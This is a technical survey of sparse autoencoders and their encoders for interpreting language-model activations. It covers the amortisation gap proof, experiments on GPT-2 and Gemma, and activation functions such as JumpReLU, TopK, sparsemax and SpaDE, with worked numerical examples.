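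To train the network, Gregor and LeCun kept the dictionary fixed and computed the optimal code z* for each training input with a conventional algorithm. They then adjusted the network by gradient descent to reduce ½‖z* − z⁽ᵀ⁾‖², where z⁽ᵀ⁾ is the network's output. A second network, built from an algorithm that updates one coefficient at a time, reached the same approximation error as that algorithm with a tenth of the computation.

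Gregor and LeCun explain that learned matrices can beat the ones derived from the dictionary because their network only has to work for inputs drawn from the same distribution as its training data, while ISTA has to work for every possible input. They give no guarantee for other inputs, or for running the network for more steps than in training.

Besides differing from LISTA in its number of steps, an SAE has no target codes and learns the dictionary at the same time as the encoder. Its training loss is the sparse coding objective evaluated at the encoder's code, so training reduces that objective without computing the best code for comparison. LISTA would also need many more parameters than an SAE at the dictionary sizes researchers use for language models. For 16,896 atoms, S has about 285 million entries, compared with 13 million in the encoder matrix of an SAE with 768-dimensional inputs.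 Gregor and LeCun suggest keeping many entries of S at zero or giving S a low rank.

### The amortisation gap theorem

The problem with d₃ above reflects a general limit. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, consider activations x = Dz for all codes z with at most k non-zero entries, where k ≥ 2. They assume that D satisfies the restricted isometry property and that d is at least k·log(M/k) but less than M, so that compressed sensing can recover the codes. They prove that an encoder consisting of one linear map and a nonlinearity must then have a non-zero amortisation gap.

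The proof compares the rank of two matrices. In a slightly simplified form with coefficients of 1, it goes as follows:

1. Let A = W_enc D, so that the entry A_ij is the response of unit i to atom j before the ReLU. Since A is a product of matrices that pass through only d dimensions, its rank is at most d.
2. Take the M inputs that each consist of a single atom. To recover the code for atom i, the encoder needs A_ii = 1, and A_ji ≤ 0 for every other unit j.
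3. Because k is at least 2, dᵢ + dⱼ is also an allowed input. Unit i's response to it is A_ii + A_ij, which must again be 1. Hence A_ij = 0.
4. This holds for every pair, so A is the M × M identity matrix, which has rank M. But M is greater than d, which contradicts step 1.

O'Neill and colleagues wrote the proof for ReLU without biases. They state that the result extends to biases but do not give the argument, and they leave tests of newer activation functions to future work. Two of these are TopK, which keeps the k largest responses, and JumpReLU, which keeps the responses above a learned threshold. The proof appears to hold for both, because they leave the responses they keep unchanged. Unit i's response must then equal the true coefficient whether or not atom j is present, which again forces A_ij to be zero. A fixed bias doesn't change this, because it adds the same amount in both cases.

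The amortisation gap theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that shallow ReLU autoencoders can recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues explain that those proofs are local, meaning they assume that the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. The proofs also assume that the codes come from a particular random distribution, and they establish approximate recovery or recovery with high probability. The theorem is about exact recovery of every allowed code, including those with the worst interference.

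People who interpret a network could tolerate small errors in the coefficients, or failures on very rare inputs. The theorem does not bound the gap, so experiments are needed to show how much the gap matters in practice.

### Tests on artificial data

O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, with 3 atoms active in each input. They compared four ways of finding codes:

- an ordinary SAE encoder;
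- a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds at least one hidden layer to the encoder but keeps the linear decoder;
- sparse coding, which optimises each input's code and learns its own dictionary;
- inference-time optimisation, which keeps a trained SAE's dictionary but discards its encoder and optimises each code instead.

They scored the codes with the *mean correlation coefficient*, or MCC. To compute it, one correlates the coefficients of each true feature with those of each learned feature across inputs, then matches true and learned features one to one to maximise the total. The MCC is the average absolute correlation of the matched pairs, and it equals 1 if the method recovers every feature up to order and scale. Applying the same procedure to the atoms instead of the coefficients gives a score for the dictionary.

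When O'Neill and colleagues trained the encoders directly on the true codes, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder's. The difference was slightly larger with 1,000 atoms, 200 dimensions and 20 active atoms. When the methods received the true dictionary but not the codes, MLPs beat the SAE encoder by almost 10%, and inference-time optimisation did best.

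In practice, neither the codes nor the dictionary is known. When this was tested, the SAE, the MLP and inference-time optimisation recovered the codes about equally well, with the MLP slightly ahead, while sparse coding did more than 10% better. Sparse coding and the MLP also learned dictionaries that scored about 10% higher than the SAE's. Optimising the codes helped a great deal with the true dictionary but hardly at all with the one the SAE had learned.

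Sparse coding beat the SAE at nearly all the sizes tested. Its lead was larger where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible, and smaller when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in language. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes the true coefficients as draws from a normal distribution, which would make half of them negative, and a ReLU encoder cannot output negative numbers. If the experiments followed this description, some of the SAE's errors came from this restriction rather than from amortisation.

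### Tests on GPT-2

For a real model, O'Neill and colleagues used the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions. They trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on 406 million tokens of web text. For per-input coding, they ran the locally competitive algorithm for 100 steps per batch.

To test interpretability, they drew 500 features at random from each dictionary. The language model GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each feature based on the ten tokens that activated the feature most strongly and the output tokens that the feature promoted or suppressed. A second copy used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The F1 score combines the share of its positive predictions that were correct with the share of activating examples it found, and a perfect score is 1.

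| Encoder | NMSE | Mean L0 | Atoms never active | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Per-input coding | 0.070 | about 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP had a lower error than the SAE with fewer active atoms, and its features were much easier to explain. Per-input coding had the highest error but used only about half as many active atoms, so it might not reconstruct worse at equal sparsity. None of its coefficients were exactly zero, so O'Neill and colleagues counted only those above 0.00001 as active, and its L0 depends on that cutoff. They attribute its low interpretability score to poor training, since they had not optimised their implementation for data of this size.

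A median F1 of 0.6 is low, because answering "activating" every time would score 0.67 on equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples. The second copy of GPT-4o received at least five of each per feature.

Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder because a stronger one might find features that the model itself cannot access. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because a transformer's activations come from many layers of nonlinear computation. Their experiment with the MLP shows that a stronger encoder need not produce less interpretable features, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses those features, since the score depends only on whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active. They also say that the MLP's large lead over the SAE still needs an explanation.

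### Wrong codes or wrong atoms

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the artificial data from the previous section to find out whether an SAE's errors come from its encoder or its dictionary. The first concept appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the second half during testing.

FISTA with the true dictionary, the "oracle" in these experiments, had an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones. The classifier that had to detect the first concept did not do consistently better with SAE codes than with raw activations. With 100 concepts, SAEs with ReLU or TopK levelled off at an MCC between 0.35 and 0.45 as the training set grew to 100,000 examples, and the JumpReLU version got worse.

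To separate the two possible causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. FISTA started from a code of zeros in the "frozen decoder" version and from the encoder's code in the "warm start" version. After 100 iterations the two versions gave the same result, as expected for a convex problem. In the main comparison, the original SAE and both FISTA versions had an MCC of roughly 0.15 to 0.4, while learning a new dictionary with FISTA gave about 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes. The SAE's atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

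In some of their other results, the encoder accounts for more of the shortfall. With 5,000 concepts and a better choice of λ, FISTA on a frozen dictionary reached about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the SAE's own encoder. The oracle reached about 0.95, so most of the shortfall still came from the dictionary. In an appendix, they also report consistent gains from the frozen and warm-start versions, especially on new combinations.

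The most informative exception is the TopK autoencoder with 100 concepts, whose atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. With this dictionary, FISTA reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. The TopK encoder's codes levelled off below 0.45 in the experiment on training set size, which also used 100 concepts. If the two experiments are comparable, the encoder limited performance more than the dictionary did.

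This dictionary was also a good starting point for further learning. Alternating FISTA with updates to the atoms raised the MCC from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds, whereas starting from a random dictionary took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. At 5,000 concepts and above, neither starting point led to a good dictionary.

They also measured how many of the active features were correct. With 5,000 concepts, 10 of them active, the ReLU encoder activated about 120 features and the JumpReLU encoder about 300, and in both cases fewer than 1% were correct. TopK activated the right number, but only 3% were correct. These figures do not measure the encoder alone, because matching learned features to concepts requires atoms that resemble the true ones.

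### The test on Gemma

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues used classification accuracy to compare methods on real activations. The task came from Kantamneni and colleagues, who had found that SAE codes did not improve on raw activations. It consists of eight text-classification datasets, on each of which one trains a classifier on the codes. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, the average accuracies with dictionaries of 16,384 atoms were:

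| Input to the classifier | Mean accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input coding with its own dictionary | 95.79% | 0.06 |
| TopK SAE | 94.63% | 0.05 |
| Raw activations | 95.62% | 0.04 |

Per-input coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. It beat raw activations by an average of 0.17 points, but trailed them on two datasets. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, per-input coding scored 92.38%, while the SAE and raw activations both scored 92.21%. Each method used three random seeds, so such small leads over raw activations are weak evidence.

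A corrigendum to the paper replaced the standard deviations in the Gemma table with standard errors, added those missing for raw activations and fixed the highlighting of the best results. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say these changes do not affect their conclusions.

The test also leaves the main questions open. It includes no unseen combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text. Per-input coding also learned its own dictionary, so its lead over the SAE could come from better atoms, better codes or both.

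### Whether the two papers conflict

O'Neill and colleagues emphasise the encoder's limits, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the dictionary, but their findings mostly agree. Both found that per-input optimisation gives clearly better results with the true dictionary but helps much less with a trained SAE's dictionary.

The encoder may be partly why that dictionary is poor. During training, the encoder's coefficients determine which atoms each input updates, so an encoder that activates the wrong atoms also causes the wrong ones to be updated. The artificial tests by O'Neill and colleagues support this, since replacing the SAE's encoder with an MLP improved the dictionary even though the decoder had the same form. Amortisation could therefore do most of its damage during training, and changing the encoder afterwards cannot undo that damage. Amortisation is not the only difficulty, because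 dictionary learning with FISTA also failed at 5,000 concepts.

The papers point towards different remedies. O'Neill and colleagues recommend more expressive encoders. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder in a toy problem with three concepts, two active at a time, in two dimensions. The encoder then recovered the pairs of concepts in its training data almost perfectly, but for the one pair left out of training, it returned codes belonging to the training pairs. O'Neill and colleagues tested their MLPs only on data like the training data, so the gains could disappear on new combinations. The toy problem is too small to show whether this would happen in a language model, where training covers far more combinations.

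### Unrolled matching pursuit

An encoder that runs a few fixed steps is a compromise between one pass and full optimisation. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built one from matching pursuit and called it MP-SAE. It runs for T steps, so at most T atoms are active. The encoder has no weight matrix of its own, so the model has about half as many parameters as an ordinary SAE. The dictionary is trained by backpropagation through all the steps.

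This encoder compares atoms with the residual, so it avoids the one-pass mistake on (2, 1, 0). Each step leaves a residual perpendicular to the atom just selected, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared error falls by the square of the amount added to the coefficient. Running more steps than in training therefore does not increase the error, whereas changing k after training can make a TopK autoencoder worse.

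Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAE with four one-pass SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. MP-SAE reconstructed the images better than the others at every sparsity level tested. With ten active atoms per image, it also kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. The atoms it selected first tended to look like whole digits, and later ones added individual pen strokes.

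The matching-pursuit SAE's atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary than those of the other SAEs, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. One-pass encoders work best when all atoms are nearly perpendicular, so training them favours such dictionaries even if the real features overlap, whereas training with matching pursuit does not.

The same group's companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tests a case where this matters. Its artificial data contain 20 concepts in a two-level hierarchy, with 11 parents, three of which have three children each. SAEs with ReLU or BatchTopK (a form of TopK that lets the number of active atoms vary between inputs) learned child atoms that pointed partly along their parents. Matryoshka SAEs, designed for hierarchies, separated the levels but distorted the overlaps between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both the separation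 between levels and the overlaps between siblings when those overlaps were small or moderate, but did worse when they were large.

On the final layers of four image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, MP-SAE explained more variance than one-pass SAEs at similar sparsity. CLIP represents images and captions in a shared space, where the one-pass SAEs mostly learned features that respond to either images or captions, while MP-SAE learned more features that respond to both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents the method as a tool for hierarchical features rather than a generally better SAE, and warns that it may be poorly suited to other kinds of structure.

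Matching pursuit still cannot undo a mistaken choice of atom, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that overlap between atoms also distorts its coefficients. For example, if the input is 2d₁ + d₃ in the four-atom dictionary, matching pursuit first gives d₁ a coefficient of 2.4, because d₃ adds 0.4 to the inner product, and then gives d₃ only 0.84. FISTA adjusts both coefficients together and, with λ = 0.1, returns 1.93 and 0.93. The steps of matching pursuit must also run one after another, which makes poor use of graphics processors.

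### Optimising codes after training

Inference-time optimisation requires no change to training, so researchers can apply it to any existing SAE. The experiments above suggest that it helps mainly when the dictionary is good. As a practical compromise, Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest training the dictionary with an SAE or LISTA and then computing the codes with FISTA, starting from the encoder's output if that saves time.

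*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes a method with no trained encoder. Its atoms are activations collected from the language model. Each atom is labelled with the prompt and token that produced it, which gives a first indication of what it represents. The method uses matching pursuit to express a new activation as a sparse combination of these atoms.

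## How the activation function decides which atoms are active

A one-pass encoder uses a matrix multiplication and biases to compute a score vᵢ for each of the M atoms, and an activation function turns these scores into a code. The function both chooses the active atoms and sets their coefficients. Most alternatives to ReLU exist because ReLU cannot do both well at once.

### ReLU and shrinkage

ReLU sets zᵢ = max(vᵢ, 0), so an atom is active whenever its score is positive. It doesn't fix the number of active atoms or set a minimum size for their coefficients, so sparsity has to come from the L1 penalty, which lowers the scores during training.

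The penalty also makes the remaining coefficients too small. Suppose an input consists of one atom d of length one with strength c, so that x = cd, and the decoder is fixed. The loss for a coefficient z ≥ 0 is

(c − z)² + λz.

Its derivative, −2(c − z) + λ, is zero at z = c − λ/2. The coefficient that minimizes the loss is therefore λ/2 smaller than c, or zero if c is below λ/2. This is the soft thresholding of ISTA, with λ/2 in place of λ because this loss does not halve the squared error. The resulting error is usually called *shrinkage*. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example c = 1 and λ = 1, where the autoencoder returns ½ although it could reconstruct the input perfectly.

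Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure shrinkage in a trained autoencoder by finding the number γ that minimises the squared error when all reconstructions are divided by it. This γ equals the average of ‖x̂‖² divided by the average of x̂·x, which is ½ in the example and 1 without shrinkage. For ReLU autoencoders trained on the neurons of a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ rose.

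Adjusting the biases does not solve the problem. With tied weights, the four-atom dictionary gives d₃ a score of 1.2 on the input (2, 1, 0), whose code should not use d₃. A bias of −1.2 on that unit removes the false positive, but it also lowers the unit's score by 1.2 on every other input, so the input 2d₃ gets a coefficient of 0.8 on d₃ instead of 2.

### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues separate the two jobs. Their Gated SAE computes

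z = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag),

where 1[·] is 1 for each atom that meets the condition and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gate chooses the atoms, and the second factor sets their coefficients. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number, so the design needs only 2M more parameters than a ReLU autoencoder.

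The gate is a step function with a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train it directly. The loss therefore has three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(v_gate)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_gate‖².

Here v_gate contains the gate's scores before the step function is applied, and x̂_gate is a second reconstruction that uses ReLU(v_gate) as its code. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. The third term keeps the gate's scores informative about the input. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the gate's coefficients, which the L1 penalty shrinks, cannot alter the atoms. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the copy, performance fell. The second reconstruction increases the computation per training step by about half.

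Gated autoencoders had a γ of about 1, but removing shrinkage explains only a small part of their advantage over ReLU autoencoders. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained ReLU autoencoder, froze the directions of its encoder rows and atoms, and learned only a new scale and shift for each coefficient. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the Gated autoencoder remained. Evidently, training with the L1 penalty had also produced worse directions, which correcting the coefficients afterwards cannot fix.

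In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with a different method. They kept a trained encoder's choice of atoms for each input and optimised only the non-zero coefficients. For ReLU autoencoders, the optimised coefficients were larger on average, as one would expect after shrinkage. Reconstruction improved, but not enough to match TopK autoencoders.

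### JumpReLU

Because the gate and the coefficients share their directions, a single score per atom can replace the two. If αᵢ is the learned factor between the rows, the gate for atom i is open exactly when its second score exceeds θᵢ = b_mag,i − αᵢb_gate,i. The Gated encoder is therefore equivalent to the function

JumpReLU(vᵢ) = vᵢ if vᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise,

which leaves scores above the threshold unchanged. With a threshold of 1.5 for d₃, the false score of 1.2 becomes zero, and the input 2d₃ still gets its full coefficient of 2. An input with d₃ at a strength of 1 would go undetected, however.

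Much the same team, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained this function directly, with a penalty on the number of active atoms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀.

With an L0 penalty, keeping the coefficient c in the one-atom case adds λ to the loss, and dropping it adds c². The best rule is therefore to keep c at full size if it is above √λ and drop it otherwise. For λ = 1, the L0 penalty removes coefficients below 1 and leaves the rest alone, while the L1 penalty removes those below ½ and subtracts ½ from the rest. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives both rules in the same way, but its thresholds are √(2λ) for L0 and λ for L1 because its loss halves the squared error.

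Training the thresholds is difficult. A tiny change in θᵢ usually changes nothing for a given input, since no score lies exactly at the threshold, so the gradient is zero. The *average* loss over all inputs does change smoothly, and its derivative with respect to θᵢ is

(E[Iᵢ | vᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ).

Iᵢ is the increase in squared error from dropping a coefficient at the threshold, E[· | vᵢ = θᵢ] averages this increase over inputs whose score is at the threshold, and pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of scores at the threshold. Gradient descent lowers the threshold if the average increase exceeds λ and raises it otherwise.

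Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this derivative from the inputs in each batch whose score falls within a narrow window around θᵢ. They use a width of 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean square of 1. A narrower window contains fewer scores, which makes the estimate noisier, while a wider one makes it more biased. The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, so the encoder, biases and atoms learn from the reconstruction error alone.

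With this loss, one cannot choose the L0 in advance and has to try several values of λ. *Jumping Ahead* also describes a penalty that aims at a target,

λ(‖z‖₀/L0_target − 1)².

Large releases still use JumpReLU. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The target L0 values are 80 and 160, and the window width is again 0.001.

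Some JumpReLU features are active on more than 10% of tokens. In a dictionary of 131,072 atoms, there are fewer than 80 of these features (under 0.06%), and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found them harder to interpret than the others. TopK autoencoders have at least as many. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that such features reflect real structure in the language model rather than a failure of training.

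### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK keeps the k largest scores for each input, so the L0 is k. Gao and colleagues train it on the reconstruction error without a sparsity penalty, so it causes no shrinkage. One can view TopK as a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly k atoms are active.

TopK's weakness is that it gives every token the same number of atoms, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. Gao and colleagues call this probably suboptimal and would ideally constrain only the average L0. They also found that the autoencoder overfits to k. When they kept more atoms after training than during it, the error fell slightly at first and then became much worse. Training on the sum of two losses, one with k atoms and one with 4k atoms at an eighth of the weight, removed this problem but slightly reduced accuracy at k. When k was very large, with 512 active atoms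 for GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activations, many features were active on a large share of tokens and noticeably harder to interpret.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch. For n inputs, BatchTopK keeps the n·k largest scores across the batch. Suppose k = 2 and the four-atom dictionary receives a batch of two inputs, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5). Their scores are (2, 1, 1.2, 0) and (0, 0, 0.41, 0.5), where 0.41 is rounded. TopK keeps two atoms for each input. BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores, which are 2, 1.2, 1 and 0.5, so it activates three atoms for the first input and one for the second.

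*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that TopK amounts to a penalty per active atom that is set separately for each input, while BatchTopK uses the same penalty per atom across the whole batch. In a trained autoencoder, Bussmann and colleagues saw a single active atom on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with few active atoms were beginning-of-text markers, which carry little information.

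An input's code should not depend on the other inputs in its batch, so after training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold. They compute it by taking the smallest score kept in each batch and averaging over many batches. BatchTopK then becomes a JumpReLU with one threshold for all atoms. Because BatchTopK compares raw scores, an input with a larger norm can also take up more of the active atoms allowed per batch without containing more concepts.

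*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art, but argues that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. Setting L0 directly is convenient, but it still requires knowing the right value.

In their usual forms, these functions don't output negative coefficients, so a direction that the language model uses with both signs needs two atoms. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) modifies the Gated design to allow coefficients of either sign.

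### Dead features

When a sparse activation function sets an atom's coefficient to zero on a training input, the reconstruction loss gives no gradient to the atom or its encoder row. An atom that is no longer active on any input therefore receives no updates and usually stays unused. Researchers call such atoms dead features. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens.

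Dead atoms become a bigger problem as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million atoms in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary were alive. In their own experiments without countermeasures, up to 90% of atoms died. Dead atoms waste computation and raise the reconstruction error.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead features by *resampling* them, which means periodically giving them new starting weights. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) shows a typical schedule for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 1,024 atoms. Every ten passes through the data, starting with the 20th, it resamples features that were inactive throughout the preceding pass, replacing at most 2% of the features at a time.

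Gao and colleagues use two other methods. They start training with each encoder row parallel to its atom, so that every feature initially detects the direction it writes. They also add an auxiliary loss called AuxK. They reconstruct the residual e = x − x̂ with the highest-scoring dead features, typically 512 of them, and add the squared error of this reconstruction to the loss with a weight of 1/32. This gives dead features gradients towards whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. AuxK adds about 10% to the computation. With both methods, 7% of the features in a dictionary of 16 million, or more than a million features, were still dead at the end of training.

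The form of the penalty matters too. An L1 penalty falls whenever coefficients shrink, even if the code becomes no sparser, and *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) says that this encourages features to die. The paper proposes penalising

(‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1)/(√M − 1)

instead, where ‖z‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared coefficients. This quantity is 0 for a code with one active atom and 1 for a code with M equal coefficients, and halving the whole code leaves it unchanged. JumpReLU autoencoders in *Jumping Ahead* had few dead features without resampling or an auxiliary loss.

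### Sparsemax

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement for attention's softmax that can return exact zeros. For a vector of scores s, it finds the closest vector of weights that are non-negative and sum to one:

sparsemax(s) = the p that minimises ‖p − s‖², subject to pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σpᵢ = 1.

The solution subtracts one number τ from all scores and sets negative results to zero,

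pᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0),

with τ chosen so that the weights sum to one. This is a soft threshold that depends on all the scores together. Three steps find it:

1. Sort the scores from largest to smallest, s₍₁₎ ≥ s₍₂₎ ≥ …
2. Find the largest m for which 1 + m·s₍ₘ₎ is greater than the sum of the m largest scores. This is the number of non-zero weights.
3. Set τ to the sum of those m scores minus 1, divided by m.

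On the input (2, 1, 0), the four atoms get the scores (2, 1, 1.2, 0), which are 2, 1.2, 1 and 0 in sorted order. The condition holds for m = 2 because 1 + 2 × 1.2 = 3.4 is greater than 3.2. It fails for m = 3 because 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 is less than 4.2, and it also fails for m = 4. Two atoms are therefore active, τ = (3.2 − 1)/2 = 1.1, and the weights are (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0).

The active atoms are d₁ and d₃, but they should be d₁ and d₂. Sparsemax makes atoms compete without accounting for which ones overlap, so it does not produce explaining away. An atom with a higher score never gets a smaller weight than one with a lower score.

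Adding the same number to every score has no effect, since τ rises by that number too. Multiplying the scores does change the result:

| Scores multiplied by | τ | Weights | Active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.04 | (0.44, 0.24, 0.28, 0.04) | 4 |
| 1/√3 | 0.475 | (0.68, 0.10, 0.22, 0) | 3 |
| 1 | 1.1 | (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |

The factor 1/√3 is attention's usual 1/√d scaling, with d = 3. For these scores, sparsemax leaves only one atom active once the factor reaches 1.25, because the largest scaled score then exceeds the next by at least 1. Martins and Astudillo prove more generally that sparsemax reaches a single non-zero weight at a finite scale, while softmax only approaches one as the scale goes to infinity.

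Sparsemax thus needs no chosen k. The number of active atoms depends partly on the encoder's learned scale, the input's complexity and, with dot-product scores, the input's norm. The input (4, 2, 0) contains the same two concepts as (2, 1, 0) at twice the strength, but its scores are twice as large, so it activates one atom instead of two. A complex input, with many nearly equal high scores, activates many atoms. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), which builds an autoencoder on sparsemax, attributes the number of active atoms to the input's complexity, but a change in that number could equally come from a change in norm. Normalising the inputs would remove the effect of the norm but not that of the learned scale.

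The gradient of sparsemax is also sparse. With two active atoms, raising one score by 0.1 raises that atom's weight by 0.05 and lowers the other's by 0.05. Inactive atoms receive no gradient, so dead features can still occur.

### Activation functions as projections

Sparsemax projects the scores onto a set, which means that it returns the point of the set closest to them. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that the same idea covers the other functions. ReLU returns the closest vector without negative entries. TopK, when it also sets negative scores to zero, returns the closest non-negative vector with at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines two projections,

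JumpReLU(v) = ReLU(v − θ) + θ ⊙ H(v − θ),

where the step function H is 1 for positive entries and 0 otherwise. H(u) is the projection of u + ½ onto the vectors whose entries are all 0 or 1. For a score of 2 and a threshold of 1.5, the two parts are 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the original score.

Hindupur and colleagues use this to describe an autoencoder as two nested problems. The outer problem is ordinary dictionary learning, and the inner one restricts the codes to those the encoder can produce by projecting its scores. Each encoder therefore searches only some of the codes that sparse coding could use, and its restrictions suit some arrangements of concepts better than others.

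A feature's *receptive field* is the set of inputs on which it is active. The feature can represent one concept cleanly only if its receptive field contains that concept's inputs and no others.

| Encoder | Receptive field of a feature | Arrangement of concepts that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | everything on one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
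| TopK | a union of pyramids with a common tip | concepts differ in angle and need equally many atoms |
| SpaDE | a union of regions near a learned point | concepts lie at a distance from one another |

The flat boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals zero for ReLU or θᵢ for JumpReLU. BatchTopK belongs in the same row after training because it then uses a fixed threshold. TopK produces pyramids because, without a bias, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies all scores by that number and leaves their order unchanged. TopK therefore selects the same atoms for a weak and a strong input in the same direction.

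There is some evidence that real concepts violate these assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues cite work in which days of the week form a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts need only one direction. They also cite work on features that depend on an activation's magnitude. They designed SpaDE, the "sparsemax distance encoder", to handle such concepts.

### SpaDE

SpaDE gives each atom a *prototype* wᵢ, a learned point in the space of activations, and computes

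z = sparsemax(−c‖x − w₁‖², …, −c‖x − w_M‖²),

where c is a learned positive scale. Atoms with nearby prototypes get the largest coefficients. The decoder then forms the weighted sum of the atoms, which are separate vectors from the prototypes. The training loss adds a penalty proportional to Σzᵢ‖x − wᵢ‖², which pulls active prototypes towards the data.

These distances are closer to dot products than they appear. Expanding the square gives

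−c‖x − wᵢ‖² = 2c wᵢ·x − c‖wᵢ‖² − c‖x‖².

The last term is the same for every atom, so it doesn't affect the sparsemax weights. The remaining terms are a dot product and a bias that depends on the prototype's length. If the four example atoms serve as prototypes and c = ½, the squared distances from (2, 1, 0) are 2, 4, 3.6 and 6. The resulting scores are −1, −2, −1.8 and −3, each exactly 3 below the dot products (2, 1, 1.2, 0), so the weights are again (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0). Using distances changes the weights only if the prototypes differ in length. For example, prototypes at (1, 0) and (3, 0) can distinguish weak from strong inputs in the same direction, which TopK cannot do.

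While the set of active atoms stays the same, SpaDE's code is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hindupur and colleagues show that SpaDE's encoder is exactly a ReLU encoder whose weights and biases change with that set. If w̄ is the mean of the active prototypes, the encoder row for atom i is 2c(wᵢ − w̄), so the encoder measures each input relative to the prototypes around it.

Since the coefficients sum to one, an L1 penalty would be constant and could not cause shrinkage. But the coefficients also cannot all grow to match a larger input. Atoms of length one could never reconstruct (2, 1, 0), whose length is about 2.24, so SpaDE does not fix the lengths of its atoms. With atoms three times as long as d₁ and d₂, the coefficients 2/3 and 1/3 reconstruct (2, 1, 0) exactly. Hindupur and colleagues prove that this works for any finite data set generated by standard sparse coding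 with non-negative codes, after rescaling the data and adding an atom of length zero whose coefficient brings the sum to one. They prove that suitable codes exist but do not prove that SpaDE's encoder finds them.

### Tests of the assumptions

Hindupur and colleagues compared SpaDE with ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders in four settings. In three of them, they scored features with F1, treating a feature's activity as a prediction that the input belongs to a given concept.

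The simplest data set had six round clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. Their centres were 60 degrees apart and lay alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. A straight line can separate each outer cluster from the rest, but every half-plane that contains an inner centre also contains at least one outer centre. ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster and at most 0.5 on an inner one. A feature that covers an inner cluster and both its outer neighbours scores 0.5, since only a third of its positive predictions are correct. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds, though it sometimes split a cluster between features. TopK did rather poorly on both, even though the clusters all lie at different angles. Training may therefore fail to find a clean feature even when the geometry allows one.

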